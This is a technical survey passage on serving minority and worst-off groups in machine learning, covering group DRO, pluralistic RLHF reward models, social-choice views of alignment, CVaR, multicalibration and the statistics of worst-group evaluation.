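Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply group DRO to difficulty levels instead of tasks. They sort prompts into levels by how often at least one of eight answers is right. A prompt changes level as the model improves, but only after its rate crosses a boundary by some margin, so that chance results do not move it back and forth.

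One version of the method gives more weight to levels with a high average loss. Another keeps the average number of answers per prompt fixed but samples more answers at levels where the gradient is noisier. The best number of answers at each level is proportional to the square root of the gradient's variance, much like the rule for dividing a data budget between groups with different noise.

The researchers tested the two versions separately on mathematics problems, using models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with GRPO, the first version raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts by an average of 10.6%, and the second raised it by 10.1%. Both versions shifted effort towards problems at the edge of what the model could solve.

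These gains are in average performance, so they do not show that any particular task improved. The first version also uses the GRPO loss to choose weights, which Ramesh and colleagues consider unreliable. That may do little harm here, because a problem the model always fails gives no gradient anyway. The problem is more serious for a developer who must serve every task, because a task where the model gets no answers right could look like one it has mastered.

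### How one reward model follows the majority

Ramesh and colleagues could compare tasks because a right answer earned the same reward in each. Answers to open-ended questions have no such scoring rule, so developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

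$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Training then raises the average reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the probability of each answer $y$ is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

Suppose 80% of people like detailed answers and 20% like short ones, and everyone chooses their favourite kind 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the detailed answer wins $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is $\log(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$ in favour of detail. If the starting model gives both kinds equally often and $\beta=0.25$, the trained model gives the detailed answer 98.5% of the time. The 20% of people who like short answers get one only 1.5% of the time, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

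#### The impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower bound on how much a group loses under a pooled reward. The loss is the difference between the best value of the training objective under the group's own reward and the value the pooled model achieves. For group $u$, their Theorem 1 states that

$$\text{loss}_u\ge\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u).$$

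Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, and $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences stand out from those of other groups. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities, so it is the same for both. In an 80:20 split, the minority's bound is therefore four times the majority's. The other symbols are constants that depend on the model and its features. The proof squares the error in the reward, which suggests that the factor $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should be squared too, and this would weaken the bound but not remove it.

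The theorem assumes that each group follows a Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in a fixed set of bounded features, and that data are unlimited. It also assumes that one reward model can describe the pooled choices exactly, although a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. The theorem shows that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons cannot serve a distinctive group perfectly. It does not show that some other single model could, and no single model can serve two groups perfectly when they want opposite answers.

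#### One reward per group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward $r_u$ for each group and maximising the lowest of the groups' average rewards. If they do not know the groups, they assign each annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refit the models and repeat. Each reinforcement learning update then uses the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

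GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with opposed preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the reward model did slightly worse than guessing on the minority.

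The MaxMin-RLHF experiments then used a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. On three pairs of groups, models trained with a single reward from data split 10:1 between majority and minority won only 45% to 46% of comparisons for the minority. MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% for the same groups, but its training data were evenly split. A fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on evenly split data, which won 52% to 54%. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance. It also doesn't show how well MaxMin-RLHF works when the worst-off group is small.

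### When the worst-off group also has little data

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF performs worse when the worst-off group supplies few comparisons. The method maximises the lowest estimated reward across groups, but a reward model fitted to a few comparisons can be badly wrong, so raising the estimate may do little for the group's true reward.

Their remedy is to let groups share part of the reward model. They write group $u$'s reward parameters as

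$$\theta_u=Bw_u,$$

where the columns of $B$ describe $K$ traits of an answer and $w_u$ says how much the group values each one. The model learns $B$ from everyone's comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for every group that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. That looks too optimistic, because a group with no comparisons would give no information about its own $w_u$. What sharing does achieve is to leave the small group with only $K$ weights to estimate instead of a whole reward model.

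The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics. For reviews, the majority liked concise ones, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also valued concision. For mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

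| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helped on reviews at every minority size tested, but on mathematics it helped only when the minority was 10% or less. Once the minority had enough data, the shared traits may have made its reward model less accurate. MaxMin's mathematics score was also higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, so some of the differences probably reflect luck in fitting the reward models. A developer can fit reward models with and without shared traits and compare their predictions on held-out choices from the minority.

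### Can rewards be compared between people?

Maximising the lowest reward only makes sense if a reward of 2 means the same thing for every group. Comparisons cannot establish this, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the same problem arises between kinds of prompt, such as code and prose, if annotators never compare answers across them.

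The constants can change the result. In the example of detailed and short answers, each group's reward gap is $\log 9\approx2.2$. If each group's less-liked answer has a reward of zero, and we ignore the penalty for leaving the starting model, the max-min solution gives each kind of answer half the time. Adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards raises the share of detailed answers to 73%, because the minority now looks better off, even though nobody's choices have changed.

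Measuring regret removes the constants, but the groups' rewards may still be on different scales. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently people choose. Suppose the minority now picks the short answer only 73% of the time, which implies a gap of about 1.0. Its members may care less, or they may have answered carelessly. With each group's less-liked answer at zero, maximising the lowest reward gives short answers 69% of the time, because the minority gains less from each one than the majority gains from its preferred answer. Minimising the worst regret gives them only 31% of the time, because the minority also loses less when it doesn't get its preferred answer. Dividing each group's reward by its own gap gives 50%, but this assumes that the choice matters equally to both groups.

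Mukherjee and colleagues' Lemma 4.1 states that the worst-off group is always the one with the least decided preferences, as measured by the entropy of its ideal model's answers. This can't hold for all rewards, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off but leaves that entropy unchanged.

Pairwise comparisons do not measure how strongly people prefer an answer, even when their choices are perfectly consistent. If 60% of people slightly prefer one answer and 40% badly need the other, the comparisons show only a 60:40 split. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises pairwise comparisons for this, and for not separating what people want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. Before using a max-min objective, a developer should therefore collect some ratings on a scale with a fixed meaning, such as whether an answer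 solved the user's problem. People may still use such a scale differently, but the assumption that they use it the same way can at least be examined.

### The case for an average or majority rule

Averaging rewards across groups requires less information than a max-min rule because, as with ERM, adding a constant to one group's rewards does not change which model has the highest average. The scale of each group's rewards still matters. A voting rule only counts choices, so it depends on neither the constants nor the scales.

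Ordinary RLHF resembles voting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda score*, which is the probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. If developers first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, as many do, the ranking instead follows the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many alternatives an answer beats by majority vote.

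These rules can disagree. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, C, B and the other 45% rank them C, B, A. A beats each alternative with 55% of the vote, so it wins under Copeland. C gets 45% against A and 100% against B, an average of 72.5%, so it wins under Borda. Training on pooled individual choices therefore favours C, which everyone ranks first or second, while training on majority labels favours A, which 45% of people rank last. A developer who wants to protect minorities without defining any groups can start by keeping the individual choices instead of the majority labels.

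Borda has drawbacks too. It can favour bland answers over distinctive ones, and its ranking depends on which alternatives annotators see. In the example, adding eight reworded copies of C would rank A first, because most of C's comparisons would then be with its own copies, and C would win only half of those.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) argues that when users differ, it is unclear whether standard methods such as RLHF satisfy them even on average. It measures the shortfall by *distortion*, the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average the method achieves, and shows that distortion can grow exponentially with how reliably people choose the answer that is more useful to them. In response, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) analyzes RLHF with clipped rewards and concludes that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian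 aligner".

The case for pooling is strongest when annotators disagree by mistake, as they might about whether a proof is correct, because the errors tend to cancel. When annotators want different things, Harsanyi's argument for averages still supports weighting groups by their size. A max-min rule can also let a very small group, or one that dislikes nearly every answer, determine which answers everyone else gets.

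### Giving different groups different answers

A chatbot often has information about its user from settings or earlier conversations, so it can give different users different kinds of answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for training one model whose answers depend on the user's groups. The groups can overlap, and each user supplies a single comparison. With enough data, no fixed mixture of answers wins noticeably more comparisons against the model than it loses in any group.

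To turn this into a guarantee about usefulness, they assume that every user's usefulness scores lie between 0 and 1 and that one number, $\beta$, describes how reliably all users choose the more useful answer. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty used earlier.) Each group's distortion is then at most about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1},$$

which is 1.08 for $\beta=1$ and 2.53 for $\beta=5$. The bound gets worse as choices become more reliable because they then reveal less about how strongly people feel. It can be much better for a group whose members share a favourite answer.

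One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. Training used one simulated comparison per person, and held-out ratings were used to measure usefulness directly. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a leading method that gives everyone the same mixture. This means the worst-served group got roughly 93% of the usefulness of its own best fixed mixture, compared with 78% under the other method.

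The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. The developer has to define the groups in advance and know each user's groups during training and use. If group membership is unrelated to what people like, the method's worst-case guarantee is no better than the best method that treats everyone alike can offer.

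## What to do when groups are unlabelled or badly defined

Most of the methods described so far require the developer to know which group each training example belongs to, but often the developer doesn't. Users may not have disclosed their ethnicity or dialect, the law may forbid asking, or the developer may not realise that a group exists. Even when labels exist, the groups may be badly defined. The developer can then either protect every possible group above some minimum size or try to work out the groups from the data.

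### Protecting every group above a minimum size

Suppose the smallest group worth protecting makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. If we sort the losses of $N$ examples from highest to lowest, $\ell_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge\ell_{(N)}$, and $\alpha N$ is a whole number, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f)=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N}\ell_{(i)}.$$

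Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *Alpha and Prejudice* that no group with at least $\alpha N$ members can have an average loss above the average of the $\alpha N$ highest losses. The average loss of a group of $m$ examples is at most the average of the $m$ highest losses. If $m$ is larger than $\alpha N$, the extra losses are no higher than the top $\alpha N$, so including them can't raise the average.

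For example, suppose ten examples have losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5. At $\alpha=0.3$, CVaR is $(2.0+1.0+0.6)/3=1.2$, so any group of three or more examples has an average loss of at most 1.2. The bound from the average alone, $R_w/w_i$, is $0.5/0.3\approx1.67$. A group of two is too small for the CVaR bound to apply, and could have an average loss of 1.5.

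The CVaR bound is loose when the hardest examples belong to different groups. It also does not help when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. CVaR is then the average error divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, so minimising it favours the same models as minimising average error. A developer needs a graded loss instead, such as the logarithmic loss.

The developer also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing anyone's group. Li, Yao and colleagues suggest *randomised response*, a survey method that protects privacy. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. If a share $\beta$ of people say they belong to the group, the group's true share is about $2\beta-\tfrac12$. For example, if 30% say yes, the estimate is 10%. The estimate has twice the sampling error of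 $\beta$, so with 1,000 people its standard error is about three percentage points.

CVaR training uses only the worst examples at each step, which wastes data when $\alpha$ is small. *Alpha and Prejudice* instead gives an example more weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to that of the worst examples. Training on such an example should lower the worst losses, even if its own loss is moderate. An example with a high loss and a zero gradient gets no weight, because training on it would change nothing.

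### When the hardest examples are mistakes

A high loss can mean that the model performs poorly on a group, or that the example's label is wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the CVaR of a model that predicts the other examples correctly may come entirely from mislabelled examples. Training would then push the model to fit the wrong labels.

*DORO* (2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, the Florida arrest records. Training was unstable and gave poor results with both CVaR and a related method that spreads the weight more gradually. *Contextures* (2025) reports that both methods did worse than ERM, both on average and on the worst group. In *DORO*, removing the 200 training examples with the highest loss under an ERM model made both methods accurate and stable. Those examples might have been hard rather than wrong, so *DORO* also flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned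 data. ERM became only slightly worse, while the other two methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

A developer can discard the highest losses before calculating CVaR, but this may remove the neglected group. If we drop the loss of 2.0 from the ten examples, the mean of the next three is 0.63. A real group with losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6 would have an average loss of 1.2, nearly twice the supposed limit of 0.63.

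*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) protects only groups that a simple rule on the inputs can describe. Such a rule can pick out waterbirds on land but not randomly mislabelled examples. When the researchers added label noise to Waterbirds and CelebA, the method had clearly better worst-group accuracy than methods that upweight every high-loss example. It would still be vulnerable to systematic mistakes, such as one clinic mislabelling all its scans.

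### How poorly served users drop out of the data

A group can also become smaller because of the model. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues model this feedback loop, and note that researchers had already observed loops driven by machine learning in predictive policing and credit markets. Users who get poor results leave, so their group supplies less data for the next round of training, and the next model serves the group even worse. If group $i$ has $n_i$ users, a share $\nu(R_i)$ of them stay, and $b_i$ new users arrive, then in the next round it has

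$$n_i'=n_i\,\nu(R_i)+b_i.$$

We can apply this to the earlier model that outputs one number $t$, where the right answer is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. Suppose that in each round a fraction $e^{-R_i}$ of group $i$ stays and each group gains 1,000 users. With equal groups, ERM gives $t=0.5$, both groups keep 78% of their users, and both settle at about 4,520. If group 1 then gets 100 users ahead by chance, ERM moves $t$ slightly towards 0, fewer of group 2's users stay, and the lead grows to 117 after one round. The lead keeps growing by about 17% per round at first, and group 2's share of all users eventually shrinks towards zero. A minimax model would stay at $t=0.5$, and the lead would shrink to 78 after one round.

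Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equal treatment is unstable under ERM when the groups' risks are sensitive enough to the mix of users and users react strongly enough to changes in risk. In one of their simulations, two groups started with the same number of users and similar accuracy. In most runs, the accuracy of the group that fell behind dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. A method related to CVaR training kept that group's accuracy at about 80% without needing group labels.

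They also tested text autocompletion with 1,000 people, who typed out tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English. For African-American English, their method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard-American English. However, the researchers calculated the later rounds from these survey answers rather than by observing whether people left a real service.

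Later work has mostly extended the theory or run simulations. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models how groups grow or shrink when each has its own decision rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform where users who get no recommendation leave and are replaced, and the replacements are more likely to come from groups with a larger current share. One group that was not underrepresented at the start ended up with 8.9% of the users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same process.

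*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) is closer to practice because it uses data from a large dating platform. Ranking people to maximise matches gives some users few matches, and those users tend to leave. An algorithm that targets retention directly kept significantly more users than algorithms that maximise matches or fairness. A fairness objective therefore does not necessarily stop people from leaving. A developer who worries about this loop should measure departures as well as loss. There still seems to be no study that follows a deployed model through repeated retraining and shows a group shrinking because of it.

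### Inferring groups from errors

If a model relies on a spurious feature, its errors should come mostly from groups where that feature predicts the wrong label. *Just Train Twice* (2021) therefore trains a model briefly, raises the weight of the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a new model. The method needs group labels only in the validation set, to choose its settings.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* calculates how well errors reveal the minority. Let $m$ be the minority's share of the data, and suppose that the first model follows the spurious feature except in a fraction $e$ of cases. The minority's share of the errors is then

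$$\frac{(1-e)\,m}{(1-e)\,m+e\,(1-m)}.$$

With $m=5\%$, the minority makes up 72% of the errors when $e=2\%$, but only 17% when $e=20\%$. Wrong labels also reduce the minority's share. If the first model always follows the spurious feature but 10% of labels are wrong at random, the minority's correctly labelled examples make up only 32% of the apparent errors. This fits the results of *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, where *Just Train Twice* mainly raised the weight of mislabelled examples when labels were noisy.

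The 2026 work on latent groups uses the model's errors to build a *neural classification tree*. After a first round of training, it splits each class into an "easy" branch for examples the model got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. Each branch gets its own output, and training continues with the branches as labels. The process can repeat, with a stopping rule that doesn't use group labels. At prediction time, the branch with the highest score determines the class. The hard branches contained 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men.

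The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. GEORGE is an older method that clusters a trained network's internal representations within each class and then runs group DRO on the clusters.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7 | 89.3 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation only | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Validation only | 92.1 | 86.9 |
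| ERM | None | 63.3 | 40.3 |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0 | 86.1 |

On these two datasets, the tree recovers most of the benefit of group labels. Both favour the tree because the spurious feature is easy to learn and misleads clearly defined groups. If the minority's own features are easy to learn, its members will not end up in the hard branch. Severe class imbalance can also fill a hard branch with ordinary examples from a large class.

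### Inferring groups from representations

Clustering works better when the model already has good representations. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, study models pretrained on many tables of data. These models predict a new case by comparing it with labelled examples from the developer's own table. The researchers cluster the model's representations within each class, treat the clusters as groups, and run group DRO. They train only 0.016% of the parameters, which control how much attention the model places on each labelled example when predicting a case. In a simulation, the model placed 23% of its attention for the typical minority case on examples from that case's own group before this training, and 56% afterwards.

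They tested the method on five datasets, with groups defined by the label and an attribute such as sex or marital status. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 44.7% |
| CVaR training | None | 45.6% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 47.2% |
| TabPFN, the pretrained model | None | 47.9% |
| GEORGE | Estimated | 62.9% |
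| Group DRO | True | 71.8% |
| Adapted TabPFN | Estimated | 72.6% |
| Adapted TabPFN | True | 73.7% |

CVaR training and *Just Train Twice* hardly improved on ERM. The adapted model did almost as well with estimated groups as with true ones, but not on a separate set of census income data, where worst-group accuracy within three US states averaged 71.1% with estimated groups and 77.2% with true ones. In Massachusetts, adapting the model to estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%, while adapting it to true groups raised it to 79.3%. Adapting a model to estimated clusters that do not match the groups people care about can therefore lower accuracy for those groups.

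Raising the number of clusters per class from two to eight cut worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 61.4% on the five datasets, but made little difference on the census data. An automatic rule based on how well the clusters separate chose two every time. A developer cannot tell from the clusters alone whether they match the real groups, so even a few hundred true group labels would be very useful for checking.

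### Groups that change between training and use

Even when group labels are correct, worst-group training protects only against changes in the groups' proportions, not against changes within a group. Changes within a group are a particular risk for small groups, whose few training examples may not represent the people the model is later used on.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, protect against both kinds of change. Write $z(x)$ for the network's internal representation of input $x$, and $\ell(f,(z',y))$ for the loss when the last layer receives $z'$ instead. They minimise

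$$\max_i\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\Big[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert\le\epsilon/\sqrt{n_i}}\ell\big(f,(z',y)\big)\Big].$$

At each step, training shifts an example's representation in the direction that raises its loss, up to a limit. The limit is larger for groups with fewer examples, because there is more uncertainty about those groups. Training then updates the group weights and the model as in group DRO.

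The researchers changed the smallest group between training and testing. In CelebA, blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in the test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the test images of one group by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, changed | New method, original | New method, changed |
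|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

On CelebA, group DRO lost about 30 points and the new method lost 18. Some of that loss may be unrelated to the shift, since people in glasses could be harder to classify anyway. On Waterbirds, both methods did slightly worse after the change, once the researchers had corrected the original labels for three species. With those corrections, accuracy on the original data was 94.1% for group DRO and 95.1% for the new method. Without them, both methods seem to improve on the changed data.

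Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*. Instead of setting a fixed limit on the shift, they subtract a penalty that grows with its size. Both methods cover only small shifts from the training examples, so neither can prepare a model for a kind of patient whose scans look completely different.

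### Small groups inside larger ones, and groups that overlap

A group's risk is an average, so it can hide a smaller group, just as the overall average can. Finding that smaller group does not guarantee better results for it. In one test, neural classification trees had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 after training on only a twentieth of the usual number of 8s. The 8s made up about 1% of their class, so a model could misclassify all of them and still be right on about 99% of that class in the training data. The tree's hard branch captured 71% of the 8s, but its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for ERM and 96.8% for group DRO with true labels.

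Overlapping groups can hide problems too. Suppose that four equally large sets of patients have these risks:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Older | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Men, women, younger patients and older patients all have an average risk of 0.2, so checking those four groups reveals no problem. But younger women and older men have three times the risk of younger men and older women. Group DRO could treat every combination of attributes as its own group, but ten yes-or-no attributes would give 1,024 combinations, many with almost no examples. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem on their five datasets by pairing each attribute with the label separately, but this approach can miss a pattern like the one in the table.

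### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* gives a different guarantee across many overlapping groups. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. For example, 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of disease should turn out to have it. A multicalibrated model meets this condition within every group on a list. For an outcome $y$ that is 0 or 1, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures how far a model $f$ falls short by

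$$\max_{g}\sum_v\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\big]\Big|,$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 for members of group $g$ and 0 for everyone else, and the sum covers every probability $v$ that the model predicts. Suppose half the patients are women, 40% of women and 20% of men have a disease, and the model gives everyone a 30% risk. It is calibrated overall, but its multicalibration error is $0.5\times0.1=0.05$.

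Multicalibration, unlike minimax training, does not require a trade-off between groups, because the true probability of the outcome given the input satisfies the condition for every group at once, provided that the input determines group membership. A noisy group also cannot dominate training, because unpredictable outcomes do not count as errors if the predicted probabilities are right. But calibration does not guarantee low loss. If 40% of women and 20% of men have a disease, predicting 40% for every woman and 20% for every man is calibrated for both groups but does not distinguish sick people from healthy ones within either group.

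The 2026 paper settles how many examples multicalibration needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a developer needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples instead of four. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formulas give 1 million examples for multicalibration and 10,000 for ordinary calibration. The list of groups can be long, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of its length.

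The higher rate of $1/\varepsilon^3$ applies when the list of groups grows as the target error shrinks, even if it grows very slowly. If the list is fixed, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. Three groups, for example, divide people into at most eight combinations, and the model can predict the average outcome in each. The proof for longer lists uses groups that force the model to learn the true probability for many inputs. The algorithm that achieves the $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate returns a randomised predictor. The best rate the paper lists for a deterministic predictor is $1/\varepsilon^7$.

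Protecting small groups this way takes many examples because the measure multiplies each group's error by its share of the population. If predictions for a group that makes up 1% of people are all too high by 0.1, the measure counts that error as only 0.001. By the $1/\varepsilon^3$ formula, guaranteeing a smaller error through the overall target would take about a billion examples. A developer who knows which small group is at risk would do better to collect examples from that group directly, since about 100 are enough to estimate its average outcome to within roughly 0.1.

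## Checking whether every group is well served

To check how well a model serves its worst-served group, people usually measure its accuracy on each group and report the lowest figure. That figure tends to be too low, because it often comes from a group whose test sample happened to be unusually hard. If the developer also used group accuracy to choose between models, the chosen model's score on the same data can be too high.

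### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and the developer tests it on 50 examples from each. Chance alone gives each group's measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. On average, the lowest of the ten scores is about 71% and the highest about 88%, so a model that serves every group equally well appears to have a gap of about 17 points between its best and worst groups.

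With 100 groups of 50 examples, the lowest score averages about 65%. With ten groups of 500, it averages about 77%. The bias almost disappears when one group is much worse than the others, because that group then has the lowest score nearly every time. If one group's true accuracy is 60% and the other nine are at 80%, the lowest score averages less than half a percentage point below 60%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six common ways of summarising the differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst. All six overstated the true differences in their simulations. For the variance of accuracy across $k$ groups, they derive the size of the error:

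$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard error of group $i$'s score. Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the bias.

Many analysts would put an interval around such a summary by *bootstrapping*, which means resampling the test data with replacement and recalculating the summary each time. This makes the bias worse, because each resample adds chance variation to what the data already contain. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 examples each, all with a true accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 trials, the 95% bootstrap interval for the variance never included zero, even after the correction above. When they also subtracted the variation that bootstrapping adds, 99.7% of the intervals included it.

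The correction can reverse a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to identify people who earn over \$50,000. The share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to differ significantly by race and by age, but with the full correction, the intervals for these differences included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set.

### Testing a claim about every group

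A developer should start with an interval for each group's score. With 50 examples and an accuracy of 80%, a 95% interval extends about 11 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points either way takes about 250 examples, and narrowing it to 2 takes about 1,500. A small group needs as many examples as a large one for the same precision. A random sample would need about 25,000 people to include 250 from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so sampling small groups separately usually takes less work.

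To show that every group's accuracy is above 75%, the developer can check that the lower end of each group's interval is above 75%. This needs no adjustment for the number of groups, because the claim can be wrongly accepted only if a group that falls short passes its own test, and that test already limits the chance of this. An adjustment is needed to claim that some group is below 75%, because a false alarm in any group would be enough to support the claim. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Lowering each test's chance to 0.5% reduces the overall chance to about 5%.

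The developer can estimate the worst group's accuracy by using half of the test examples to find the lowest-scoring group and the other half to measure that group's accuracy. In the ten-group example, this estimate averages 80%, which is correct. If the groups' true accuracies differ, the developer may pick the wrong group from the first half, which makes the estimate too high on average. The lowest score on the full test set is too low on average, so the two figures give a rough range for the true minimum.

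Some groups are too small for any of these checks. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and only 6 are Hispanic females over 80. The paper uses regression to estimate performance, with intervals, for groups of fewer than 25 people. The simplest way to borrow information from other groups is to give every group the overall average. *SureMap* (2024) notes that this is biased unless all groups perform equally, but that it can work well in small samples because it is much less noisy. However, borrowing pulls an unusual group's estimate towards the others, so a model that fails only on Hispanic women over 80 could look acceptable. A developer with six such patients should therefore report that the test cannot establish whether the model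 works for them.

### Choosing a model uses group labels too

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on validation data. If they choose by worst-group accuracy, they need group labels for the validation data, even when the training method uses none.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much this matters. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each of seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments, some of them toxic. The table compares choosing the model by worst-group validation accuracy with choosing it by average validation accuracy. Each figure is worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

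| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Classes reweighted | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Classes subsampled | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Groups subsampled | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

An ERM model selected by worst-group accuracy beats models from every method, including group DRO, when those are selected by average accuracy. Using group labels to select the model by worst-group instead of average accuracy improves ERM's result by about 16 points. Switching from ERM to group DRO without changing the selection rule adds 7 or 8 points.

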